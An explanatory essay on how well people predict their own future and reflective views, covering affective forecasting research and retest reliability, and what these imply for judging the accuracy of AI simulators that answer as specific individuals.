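# How well people predict their own future and hypothetical views, and whether that limits what simulators can be asked to do

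## What it means to predict one's own future or hypothetical views

Self-prediction is a person's forecast of what they will later feel, want, value or choose, or would in circumstances they have not met. People rely on it when they accept a job in another city or write instructions for their own medical care, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how well they do it. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers build AI systems that answer questions as a particular person would, and some writers propose asking these systems what the person would think after more experience or thought. How well people can answer that question about themselves may affect how much it is fair to expect of the systems.

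Suppose a survey asks Ana how important the interests of animals are, on a scale from 1 to 9, and she answers 5. The interviewer then asks her what she will answer in ten years, and what she would answer if she spent a month reading about farming, animal minds and ethics and discussing the subject with people who disagree with her. Ana says 5 for ten years from now, because she sees no reason why she would change, and, after some hesitation, 6 for after the month of study. The interviewer asks the same two questions of an AI system that has been given a long interview with Ana, and it answers 8 for ten years from now and 7 for after the month of study.

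### Feelings, later values, and views that may never form

Much of the research on self-prediction concerns how people will feel after an event, which is a simpler question than either of Ana's. Ana might predict how upset she will be, from 0 to 100, after touring a slaughterhouse next Tuesday. Researchers can check her prediction by asking her after the tour. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 people in Australia forecast their moods for the next day and the next week, then reported how they felt up to nine times a day on their phones. Even for this simpler question, the size of the error depends on when people are asked how they felt. Participants overestimated their bad feelings for the week by about 16 points out of 100 compared with their reports in the moment, and by about 8 compared with what they remembered at the end of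 the week.

Ana's answer in ten years is a value at a later date. We can also find this out by waiting, but that is slow and imperfect. The survey team may lose track of her, the phrase "the interests of animals" may come to suggest something different, and Ana may stick to 5 partly because she once said she would. Her answer may also change for reasons that have little to do with careful thought, such as marrying a vegetarian, taking a job at a dairy or seeing an advertising campaign, so it will not necessarily be wiser than the one she gives now.

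Waiting may never reveal what Ana would answer after a month of study, because she may never do the studying. Someone would have to arrange it, as people sometimes do. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses the records of a real citizen panel that had to recommend whether a halted construction project should resume. Support for resuming was 57.0% before the panel's information stage and 59.3% after it. Forecasts of people's views after they learn more can be checked against figures like these.

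But a test of this kind has to specify what happens during the month, including which books Ana reads and whom she argues with. If one reading list would leave her at 7 and another at 4, "what Ana would think after a month of study" has no single value until somebody says which month. Nobody can try both lists on the same Ana, because she is a newcomer only once. Some versions of the question ask what she would think if she knew every relevant fact and had weighed every argument. Nobody can arrange those conditions, so the only evidence on such a forecast is indirect and comes from how well the same forecaster does with conditions that people have actually gone through.

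A reflective view is one that a person would reach after more information, experience or careful thought. The month of study is meant to produce such a view, while the ten years might or might not. A forecaster could be good at predicting how people's views drift over time but poor at predicting what they would think after reflection.

### Simulators, and why anyone would ask one for a reflective view

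The AI system in the example is a simulator, which uses data about a particular person to answer as that person would. In much current work, it is an ordinary language model with a long prompt. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an automated interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They collected transcripts of some 6,500 words per person, along with answers to surveys. To simulate one of these people, the researchers pasted the transcript, the survey answers or both into the prompt, told the model to imitate the person, and held back the person's answer to the question they were testing. In the latest revision, the model given both the transcript and the survey answers chose the person's own answer on 72.8% of items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American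 opinion survey. With demographic details alone, it did so on 60.4%, barely better than the 59.3% from always picking the most common answer. Two weeks later, the participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers. Calling that last figure a ceiling would be ambiguous, because the word can refer to several different limits.

Other simulators were given each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), or people's Facebook posts, in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026).

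In all three projects, the simulator had to match an answer that the person could give when asked. Park and colleagues describe two ways their model did this. Sometimes the transcript already contained the answer, in a passage about something else. Sometimes the model inferred it from other details, such as when a participant mentioned being enrolled in school and so probably had no workplace supervisor. For Ana's views in ten years, or after a month of study, the only answer she can give now is a guess. The simulator has to infer how she would change, and matching her present opinions is only weak evidence that it can.

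Researchers have a practical reason to ask about hypothetical views. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief on an earlier version of the same project, describes the aim as answering "what if" questions, such as how people would react to a new public health message or an economic shock. Medicine has a much older version of the problem. When a patient can no longer decide, the usual standard is for relatives to choose as the patient would have, which they have to guess.

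The more ambitious reason starts from the ordinary idea of helping somebody. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring her the lemonade because you think she would ask for it if she knew that. Coherent extrapolated volition is the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very advanced AI should do, if its builders could reliably give it such a complicated goal. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, could consider more arguments and understood themselves better, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

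The philosopher Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, held roughly that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. On this view, a forecast of what Ana would want if she were better informed would be evidence about what is good for her, and her present 5 might be a mistake.

Two recent proposals would use language models for this. *Simulating Values*, a chapter of the online book *Society in Silico*, suggests forecasting what whole populations would value after long reflection and using the forecast as a target for AI. It argues against just asking people because their present answers are noisy and shaped by framing, and because real deliberation is slow and expensive. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes models trained on an individual's own writing, which would make that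 person's shifting values explicit and help them reflect on who they want to be. Because the person can object to a wrong forecast, it presumably does less harm than it would if someone acted on it without them.

### Average bias, absolute error and correlation

Whether a forecast is good depends on what one measures. Suppose the survey team finds Ana again after the ten years, along with Ben, Carla and Dev, who made the same kind of forecast about themselves. The figures are invented. The last column shows the forecasts of someone who wrote down 4 for everybody.

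| | Answer ten years later | Own forecast | Simulator's forecast | 4 for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Dev | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| **Average bias** | | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| **Average absolute error** | | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| **Correlation across people** | | 0 | 1 | undefined |

Average bias is the mean of forecast minus outcome. The four people missed by −1, +3, −1 and −1, so their average bias is zero, although none of them was right. Average absolute error ignores the signs, so theirs is (1 + 3 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.5. The simulator was 2 points too high every time, so its average bias is +2 and its average absolute error is 2.

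Correlation across people measures whether those with higher forecasts also gave higher answers later. It is the covariance of forecasts and outcomes divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Ana and Ben both forecast 5 for themselves, and one ended up highest of the four and the other lowest. Carla and Dev both forecast 3 and finished in the middle. The people with higher forecasts did not finish higher on average, so the correlation is 0. The simulator's forecasts are all 2 too high, but their order and spacing are right, so its correlation is 1. Anyone who knew about the constant error could correct every forecast by subtracting 2.

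Real forecasts often show the first of these patterns, bias together with correlation. In the study by Moeck and colleagues, people expected a worse week than they had, by the 16 points mentioned earlier, but those whose forecasts were 10 points higher reported about 4 points more bad feeling, on average, in the momentary reports. (The link disappeared when the researchers used people's memory of the week instead, possibly because fewer participants had supplied that rating.) Predictions about voting show a similar pattern. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reports that 90% of eligible students in one class said they would vote in a presidential election, and 61% did. In one of the voting studies by Dunning's group, people's predictions about themselves still correlated at 0.51 with what they did.

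Which number matters depends on how the forecasts are used. The psychologist Samuel Gosling gives an example in the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*. If a clinic has learned that its clients are generally less upset by a positive HIV test than they expected, it can still use their forecasts to decide who should see a counsellor first, because the forecasts only need to rank the clients correctly. A campaign group that wants to know the average support for animal welfare in ten years doesn't need a ranking, so the four people's own forecasts would serve it perfectly.

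The reverse pattern, in which predictions have little average bias but are poor for individuals, is easy to miss. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on three topics before and after they read Reddit comments. Six language models then predicted each person's second opinion, given the first. GPT-5-Mini had the second-largest absolute error of the six, 0.82 on a five-step scale, but the smallest average bias, about 0.01, because its large errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

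Absolute error can also make a forecaster look better than it is. The lazy forecaster, which wrote 4 for everybody, had a lower absolute error than both the simulator and the people themselves, even though it used no information about any of them. Its correlation is undefined because its forecasts do not vary. Di Cursi and colleagues found a similar pattern when models filled in a personality questionnaire from a person's posts. The models did better with people near the middle of each trait, and often stayed near central values for people at the extremes.

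Peng and colleagues give the clearest figures. They measure accuracy as 1 minus the absolute error divided by the scale's range, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. Their simulators averaged 0.748, only slightly better than the 0.734 that the same model scored with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation across people was about 0.20.

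The correlation across people is also stricter than the correlation across questions for a single person, which researchers sometimes report. A simulator can do well across questions just by predicting that people will rate honesty above punctuality, as nearly everyone does, but to do well across people it has to predict that Ana will end up giving a higher rating than Ben on the same question.

In the invented figures, the simulator predicted people's later views and the people themselves did not, so a simulator can in principle predict what its subjects cannot. Real simulators may not manage this. Suppose Ana's simulator predicts an 8, she turns out to be a 6, and its ranking of her against other people is no better than chance. Can the simulator be faulted if Ana could not predict her later view either? Its developer might say no, because the system stands in for Ana, and even she failed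 after knowing herself all her life. That answer may not satisfy someone who relied on the 8 to make a decision on her behalf.

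## Three limits that are called a ceiling

People who write about simulators use "ceiling" and "human level" for at least three different quantities. A developer who excuses the simulator because Ana failed too is treating her accuracy as a ceiling that nothing could exceed, and only one of these quantities would support that excuse.

Retest consistency is how often Ana repeats her answer when someone asks her the same question again a short time later. Self-prediction accuracy is how often she is right about what she will say later or in other circumstances. The best possible forecast is what an ideal predictor would achieve with a given set of information about Ana. Strictly, only the best possible forecast is a ceiling, and only for predictors with that information. Retest consistency helps estimate the noise in Ana's answers, which limits every forecast of them. Self-prediction accuracy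 is a benchmark that a simulator may well beat.

### Dividing by people's own consistency

The best-known use of retest consistency is in the simulations of 1,052 Americans by Park and colleagues. After a two-hour interview, participants answered the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The simulators chose each person's answers to 150 of the survey questions. To prevent the simulators from copying answers from the interview, the researchers screened all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had already more or less asked.

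They then calculated what they call normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the simulator gets right / share of answers the person repeats

If Ana repeats 80% of her answers and her simulator gets 68% of them right, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85. The first version of the study, in 2024, reported 85% for simulators built from interviews. A later revision, which still used GPT-4o, reported 83% for interviews, 82% for surveys, 86% for both together and 74% for demographic details alone. The latest revision used Claude Opus 5.5 instead, and the four figures rose to 88%, 88%, 92% and 77%.

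These figures concern opinions people already held, not forecasts of their own views, so even a score of 100% would be little evidence of how Ana would answer after a month of study. A model can also match people's answers fairly well while making little use of when they gave them. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) simulated members of a panel that had answered questions throughout the Covid pandemic. When they varied the date and the background events in the prompt, the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, stayed between 0.765 and 0.770.

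Other groups also measure simulators against people's retest consistency. *Twin-2K-500* is a dataset of about 2,000 people who each answered more than 500 questions, some of them twice. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that its standard simulators were 71.7% accurate, or about 87.7% of what it calls the human test-retest benchmark. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) compares people and a model on 68 questions from the same dataset. People's retest consistency averaged 0.82 and the model's accuracy averaged 0.76. The questions that people answered inconsistently also tended to be harder for the model (rank correlation 0.64), which is roughly what one would expect if the inconsistency reflects noise that the model cannot predict either.

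A "human ceiling" can also come from comparing one group of people with another, without asking anyone twice. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 language models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and scored how closely the resulting questionnaires resembled human data as a whole, including the correlations between questions. The best language model scored 0.81, and a statistical model fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82. The profiled employees' real answers, compared with those of another group of employees, scored 0.89. A simulator could score well on this measure even if it attributed one employee's answers to another.

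### Why a predictor can beat retest consistency

In the latest revision by Park and colleagues, simulators given both interviews and surveys had a normalised score of 1.00 on personality, but their raw correlation with people's trait scores was 0.86, compared with 0.95 when people retook the test themselves. The normalised score seems to be higher because it averages a separate ratio for each person, and someone who answered very inconsistently can have a ratio well above 1. If people's own consistency were a ceiling, no ratio could be above 1.

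For example, suppose Ana is asked several times whether battery cages should be illegal, and each time she says yes with probability 0.8, independently of her earlier answers. Two of her answers agree if both are yes, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or if both are no, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Her retest consistency is therefore 68%, but someone who always guesses that she will say yes is right 80% of the time.

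The guesser needn't know anything about Ana that she doesn't know herself. When her first answer is used to predict her second, both answers can vary, whereas a guess of "always yes" stays fixed. If she says yes with probability p, her two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, which is how often the best constant guess is right. Retest consistency equals the accuracy of the best constant guess only if Ana always gives the same answer or is equally likely to say yes or no.

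We can also run this calculation backwards. In Park and colleagues' study, participants repeated their answers 88.4% of the time on the 52 survey questions with two possible answers. If everyone were equally unsure about every question, p would be 0.938, and a perfect predictor of their leanings would be right 93.8% of the time. If they were instead certain about most questions and equally likely to give either answer on the rest, a perfect predictor would be right only 88.4% of the time. The true limit is presumably somewhere between the two. The best model in the study reached 86.1% on these questions, so it could be improved by at most roughly 2 to 8 points.

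Predicting Ana and imitating her are therefore different tasks. A faithful imitation would answer "no" one time in five, and would match her real answer only 68% of the time. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) treats imitation as the goal. In one of its samples, people gave the same answer to duplicate personality questions about 73% of the time. One model did so 54% of the time and another 99%, and the benchmark favours models close to the human figure over models that are as consistent as possible. This makes sense for a simulated survey sample, which should be about as noisy as a real one, but the same noise adds error to a forecast of what Ana will think.

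### The same argument for correlations

For answers on a scale, the usual measure of retest consistency is a correlation. Suppose many people rate the importance of animals' interests from 1 to 9. Each answer is X = T + E, where T is the person's stable view (the average answer they would give if asked many times) and E is the noise on that occasion. Suppose T has a variance of 2.56 across people and E has a variance of 1.44. If the noise is unrelated to the stable views, the answers have a variance of 4.

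Now ask everyone twice. If the noise on the two occasions is independent, the only thing the two sets of answers share is T, so their covariance is 2.56. The retest correlation, which psychologists call the reliability of the answers, is

Var(T) / Var(X) = 2.56 / 4 = 0.64

A predictor that knew everyone's stable view exactly would still miss the noise in their answers. Its covariance with the answers would also be 2.56, but the predictions themselves have a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 2. Its correlation with the answers is therefore

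2.56 / (1.6 × 2) = 0.80

which is the square root of 0.64. So a predictor can reach 0.80 even though people's own two answers correlate at only 0.64.

Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives this limit for datasets in which many people rate the same things, and checks it on real ratings. He split the raters of 1,349 films into two groups. Using one group's ratings alone, the formula predicted a correlation of 0.734 between the two groups' averages, and the actual correlation was 0.728. A perfect predictor could then reach a correlation of about 0.86 with one group's averages. The fit was worse for a set of speech recordings, where the formula gave 0.258 and the actual correlation was 0.297. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates both kinds of limit: how well a typical rater agrees with the consensus of the others, and how well an ideal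 model could do, which comes from the square root of reliability.

The choice of ceiling affects how good the simulators look. On survey questions with ordered answers, the simulators that Park and colleagues built from both interviews and surveys correlated at 0.64 with people's answers, and people's own retest correlation was 0.76. Dividing 0.64 by 0.76 gives 0.84. But a perfect predictor could have reached about 0.87, the square root of 0.76, and 0.64 is only 73% of that. Park and colleagues make a similar correction, using a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, and get 0.74.

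Their figure is slightly higher because Spearman's method also allows for noise in the simulator. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the same idea to set a limit for noisy models, which is the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities. If people's answers had a reliability of 0.64 and a simulator's had 0.81, the highest expected correlation would be 0.72. Simulator noise hardly affected Claude Opus 5.5, which chose the same survey answer 95% of the time when the researchers ran it twice with both sources.

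All these calculations depend on assumptions about the noise. *Measured or Real?* (2026) lists those behind Spearman's correction: the noise averages to zero for each case, the errors in the two measurements are independent, and no repetition of the measurement shifts every case at once. Surveys can violate each of these. If Ana remembers that she said 5 two weeks ago and says it again to be consistent, her answers will look more reliable than they are, and the estimated limit will be too high. If a farming scandal breaks between the two surveys, everybody's answers may shift together.

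Suppose Ana was in a bad mood throughout the survey, and the simulator sees all her answers except one. It may be able to infer her mood and predict part of what the calculation treats as noise. So even the square root of reliability is a ceiling only for predictors that have no information about the noise.

### When people really change their minds between the two tests

Suppose Ana watches a documentary between the two surveys, and her probability of saying yes falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Her two answers will agree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Someone who knows what she thinks at the time of each survey can still predict each answer with 80% accuracy, by guessing yes the first time and no the second. Real change lowers retest consistency, so treating all inconsistency as noise makes people seem less predictable than they are.

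Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, treat human retest reliability as a lower bound, because some of the differences between a person's answers are true changes of opinion. For one of their surveys, the two sets of answers are ten days apart, but for the General Social Survey they use a panel with two years between interviews, which leaves much more time for opinions to change.

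Park and colleagues try to avoid the problem by keeping the interval to two weeks. They compared their participants' consistency with published reliability estimates from the General Social Survey's own panels, whose members answer every two years. Their participants were more consistent on 108 of the 131 shared questions. This is consistent with people changing less in two weeks, but a short interval also makes it easier for them to remember their earlier answers.

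Two answers per person aren't enough to separate noise from change, but a third round of questions helps. Answers four years apart should agree about as well as answers two years apart if people's views are stable and their answers are merely noisy, but less well if their views are drifting.

Noise in a simulator can also look like change. Researchers often try to make simulated publics more varied, for instance by raising the randomness of the model's output or inventing life stories for the respondents. With one model that Bang and colleagues tested, these methods left the simulated people only 33–59% as reliable as real ones. A simulated survey repeated after ten days would have shown about twice as much opinion change as really occurred. If someone asked such a simulator for Ana's views now and in ten years, the difference between the answers might be only noise.

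### The no-change forecast and the skill score

The no-change forecast is the prediction that a person's later answer will be the same as their present one. Ana made this forecast when she said 5 for ten years from now. Its accuracy over any period is the share of answers that people repeat over that period. The 79.5% retest consistency in the study by Park and colleagues is therefore also the accuracy of predicting that everyone will repeat their first answers two weeks later. When a simulator has a person's present answer and is asked to predict their later views, retest consistency is closer to a minimum standard than to a ceiling.

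A skill score shows how much better a forecast is than a simple one like this:

skill score = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as the baseline scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev originally answered 5, 4, 3 and 4, and ten years later answer 6, 2, 4 and 4. The no-change forecast misses by 1, 2, 1 and 0, an average absolute error of 1. Their own forecasts had an average error of 1.5, which gives a skill score of 1 − 1.5/1 = −0.5. They would have been more accurate if they had predicted no change. The simulator, which was 2 points too high for everyone, scores −1. If its developer had detected part of this constant error and subtracted 1.5 from each forecast, the average error would have been 0.5 and the skill score 0.5.

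A positive score does not prove that the forecaster foresaw any change. In the question about battery cages, if Ana's probability of answering yes stays at 0.8, the no-change forecast is wrong 32% of the time and "always yes" is wrong 20% of the time. "Always yes" therefore has a skill score of 1 − 0.20/0.32 = 0.375, although Ana never changes her mind. It scores higher because it ignores the noise in her first answer. A fairer test of whether a simulator can predict change would use a baseline such as the average of several answers Ana gives now.

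The baseline also affects how we should read normalised accuracy. The table shows the latest survey results from Park and colleagues, along with a skill score that uses "pick the most common answer to each question" as its baseline. The error is the share of wrong answers. We calculated the skill scores from the reported accuracies, as well as the normalised figures for random guessing, the most common answer and the fine-tuned model (a smaller language model trained on the participants' own answers).

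| | Correct answers | Normalised accuracy | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% | 0.44 | −0.59 |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Simulator, demographics only | 60.4% | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Simulator, surveys | 69.3% | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Simulator, interviews | 69.4% | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Simulator, both | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuned model, both | 75.2% | 0.95 | 0.39 |
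| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 0.50 |

The normalised accuracy of 77% for demographics alone is only 2 points better than giving everyone the same answer. The simulators with both sources have substantial skill, about two-thirds of what people's own first answers provide. They had no skill in the economic games, where their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone and 0.21 for using the participants' own earlier choices.

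Some researchers already use skill scores for changes of mind. *Change My View?* (2026) asks language models how likely someone who has posted an opinion online is to change it after reading a reply. It scores them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a change, 0 for none), and compares the result with always stating the average rate of change. If 20% of posters change their minds, always saying 20% gives an average squared error of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Always saying 0% gives 0.20, for a skill score of −0.25, even though it is right about 80% of the posters.

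### What the person knows and what the simulator knows

The best possible forecast depends on the information available, and nobody can calculate it directly when that information is as messy as a two-hour interview. But comparing different methods on the same information gives some idea of it. With only the participants' age, sex, race, party and ideology, the prompted simulator of Park and colleagues got 60.4% of the survey answers right. A conventional statistical classifier got 62.1%, and a language model fine-tuned on the participants' answers got 62.2%. These methods are quite different, yet they scored within two points of each other, which suggests that there isn't much more to extract from those five facts.

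With the interviews and surveys, the fine-tuned model reached 75.2%, so the best possible forecast from that material would score at least about 75%. This is well above what the demographic details allowed, so a "ceiling for predicting Ana" is meaningful only if we specify what the predictor knows about her.

Ana and her simulator have different information. The fine-tuned model was trained on hundreds of other participants' answers to the questions it was tested on, and Ana has never seen those answers. Such information can improve accuracy a lot. The conventional classifier, given each person's other survey answers, got 57.6% right when trained on 25 other people's answers to a question, and 72.6% when trained on about 840. For predicting Ana's view in ten years, the equivalent would be records of how people like her changed over a decade.

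Ana, on the other hand, knows a lot that never came up in her interview. A model searched 200 of the transcripts for people's survey answers. It found that people had stated their answer to about one question in ten, and had stated or implied it for about four in ten. None had said how they would play the economic games. Within each game, predictions from simulators built from interviews alone correlated on average at only 0.11 with what people did, while people's own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44. Ana may also know that she is thinking of taking a job at a dairy, or that the last book she read on animal minds did not move her.

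The simulator would be at least as accurate as Ana if it had all her information and used it at least as well as she does. It could be no more accurate than Ana if she had all its information and used it perfectly. In practice neither condition holds, so neither one's accuracy limits the other's. People also make poor use of what they know, and in some studies outsiders have predicted a person's behaviour better than the person did.

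Ana's own failure is therefore not enough to excuse the simulator's 8. The developer could argue that her later answer was mostly noise, which asking her repeatedly could help to establish. The developer could also argue that nothing the simulator could have known in advance pointed towards a 6, but a single better forecast from the same information would refute that.

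## How well people predict their feelings

Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting. The best-known finding about it is the impact bias, people's tendency to expect events to affect their feelings more strongly, or for longer, than the events do.

### Break-ups and tenure decisions

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked 571 psychology students in Texas how happy they were in general, from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy). Students who had never been through a break-up also predicted how happy they would be two months after one. Their current happiness averaged 5.27, and their predictions averaged 3.89. But students who had broken up with someone in the past two months averaged 5.42, and those with older break-ups averaged 5.46.

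Students without a partner predicted more accurately. They averaged 5.17 and expected to be at 5.79 six months into a relationship. Students who had been in a relationship for up to six months averaged 5.91, and those in longer relationships averaged 5.71.

If the students had predicted that a break-up would leave their happiness unchanged, they would have missed the recently separated students' average by 0.15 points. Their actual forecast missed it by 1.53. For new relationships, a forecast of no change would have missed by 0.74 points, while the students' own forecast missed by 0.12.

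The students who made the forecasts were not the ones who had lived through the events, so these comparisons assume that the groups were otherwise alike. Someone who has never had a break-up might take one harder than someone who has. Gilbert and colleagues also point out that the forecasters may have imagined their partner leaving them, whereas some of the separated students had ended the relationship themselves.

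Their second study therefore used tenure, the permanent post that American universities grant or refuse after a trial period, because hardly any assistant professor wants to be refused. It compared forecasts from 33 current assistant professors with reports from 47 people at the same university who had got tenure in the previous ten years and 20 who had not. All used the same 7-point scale.

| | Forecast, years 1–5 | Reported, years 1–5 | Forecast, years 6–10 | Reported, years 6–10 |
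|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Did not | 3.42 | 4.71 | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Difference | 2.48 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The assistant professors expected tenure to make almost five times as much difference in the first five years as the reports suggest it did. Their predictions for the following five years were about right, so they knew that the disappointment would fade.

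Only seven of the people who replied to this well-known study had failed to get tenure in the past five years, so their average of 4.71 has a standard error of about 0.75. The difference in happiness between the people who got tenure and those who did not was not statistically significant, but with so few people that is only weak evidence that tenure makes no lasting difference, and Gilbert and colleagues themselves urge caution. The unhappiest people may also have been less likely to reply.

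A comparison between different people can only show average bias, not whether the assistant professor who expected to be most miserable would have been the most miserable. To learn that, researchers have to follow the same people from forecast to outcome, as most of the studies below do.

### Why people might expect too much

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes. People may imagine a different event from the one that happens, or rely on a mistaken popular theory about what makes people happy. They may exaggerate on purpose, to brace themselves or to make themselves study. They may also imagine their first reaction and then not adjust enough for the passage of time. Later research has concentrated on the other two.

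One source of error is focalism, which Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe as overestimating how much we will think about an event and underestimating how much other things will affect us. A football fan who imagines his team winning thinks about the game and forgets about next week's deadlines. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, describe an experiment from 2000 in which students first wrote down how much time they would spend on classes, meals, friends and other activities in the days after a big game. Their forecasts of how they would feel were then less exaggerated, though still too extreme.

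People seem to make the same mistake about the lives of others. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of this research, cites a survey in which Californians and Midwesterners were about equally satisfied with their lives, at roughly 2.8 on a scale from −5 to +5. Both groups expected Californians to be about 0.6 points more satisfied than Midwesterners. Californians liked their weather more, but it mattered less to their lives overall than people assumed.

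The other cause is that people don't foresee how they will cope. After a broken engagement, for example, a woman may come to think that her fiancé was never right for her. Gilbert and colleagues call the many ways people cope a psychological immune system, and the failure to anticipate it immune neglect, the term that gave the 1998 paper its title. They argue that the system works best when people don't notice it, since an excuse gives little comfort to someone who recognises it as one. That would explain why people don't learn from experience to allow for it.

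Focalism should make people overestimate the effects of good and bad events alike, whereas immune neglect should distort only forecasts about bad events, because people don't need to rationalise good news. The break-up study fits immune neglect well. In the tenure study, the forecasts for the first five years were too high by 0.66 for success and too low by 1.29 for failure, so both may have contributed. The paper's laboratory studies provide more direct evidence of immune neglect. Participants expected their bad feelings to last equally long whether or not the situation made rationalising likely.

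Some research on illness looks similar. In a study that the Happier Lives Institute cites, dialysis patients rated their mood at 0.7 on a scale from −2 to +2, and healthy people rated theirs at 0.8. The healthy people thought they would be at −0.4 if they were patients. In another study, people with a permanent ostomy (a surgical opening through which waste leaves the body) were more satisfied with their lives than people with a reversible one. Perhaps the permanent group had more reason to come to terms with their condition, although the two groups may also have differed medically.

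### What "in general" means

In the usual experiment, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some days or months later. The researchers then wait that long and ask how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the event. The two questions have the same wording, but Levine and colleagues suspected that people understand them differently. Someone who has just imagined losing an election may take the first question to be about the election. If so, the experiment compares a forecast of their feelings about the election with a report of their general happiness.

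They tested this with the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks before the election, students imagined that it was a few days after Barack Obama's victory. A random half predicted how happy they would feel in general, and the others predicted how happy they would feel about Obama's election. The wording made almost no difference. Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 and 7.50 on a scale from 1 to 9, and supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted 3.01 and 3.06.

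After the election, the researchers again divided the students at random between the two questions. Those who reported their feelings in general showed the usual impact bias, of about half a standard deviation for Obama's supporters and 1.4 standard deviations for McCain's. Among those who reported their feelings about the result, McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had expected, and Obama's were slightly happier than expected.

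In a second study, the researchers asked other students how they had interpreted the "in general" question. Depending on how the options were phrased, 75% or 81% said they took it to be about their reaction to the election.

A third study tried to prevent the misunderstanding. Before an exam, some students predicted how they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, and then how happy they would feel in general. Most students got a lower grade than they had expected. Of these, the students who weren't asked the two extra questions were 1.94 points happier than they had predicted, on a 9-point scale. For those who were asked, the error was 0.63 points. Confusion about the question therefore seems to have produced about two-thirds of the bias in this case.

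Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies. When researchers asked people how they felt in general some time after an event, their forecasts had been too extreme by 0.80 standard deviations on average. When researchers asked how people felt about the event itself, the figure was 0.37 after a delay and −0.01 immediately afterwards.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the meta-analysis left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion, classified studies badly, miscoded some, and included experimental conditions that researchers had designed to reduce the bias. *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) reports that Wilson and Gilbert's corrections raised the 0.37 to 0.53 and the −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies. Each average came from only seven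 studies, so a few coding decisions could change it a lot. One dispute was over whether a price that some buyers liked and others didn't should count as bad news.

Wilson and Gilbert offered another explanation for the new experiments. People might take the general question to be about the event because they expect the event to affect them greatly, and this misunderstanding would then be a form of focalism. And the extra questions in the exam study might have reminded students of things in their lives other than their grades.

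In their reply, Levine and colleagues report that students who thought the election more important were not significantly more likely to misread the question. Students who had answered the extra questions also expected to think about their grades as much as the other students expected to. Focalism is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although a single rating of importance is a rough measure of it.

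Wilson and Gilbert objected that the meta-analysis had counted a two-minute pause as a delay, although people would surely still be thinking about the event. Levine and colleagues tested this in an experiment. People who had read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death predicted that the full story would make them feel bad, at 4.92 on a 9-point scale. Others read the full story. Those who rated their feelings straight away averaged 4.33, those who first answered some questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

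Levine and colleagues take this as support for their coding, since the difference between 4.92 and 4.33 was not statistically significant. But it also partly supports their opponents, because people were 2 points too pessimistic about how they would feel two minutes after finishing a sad story, and even the immediate difference was in the direction of the impact bias.

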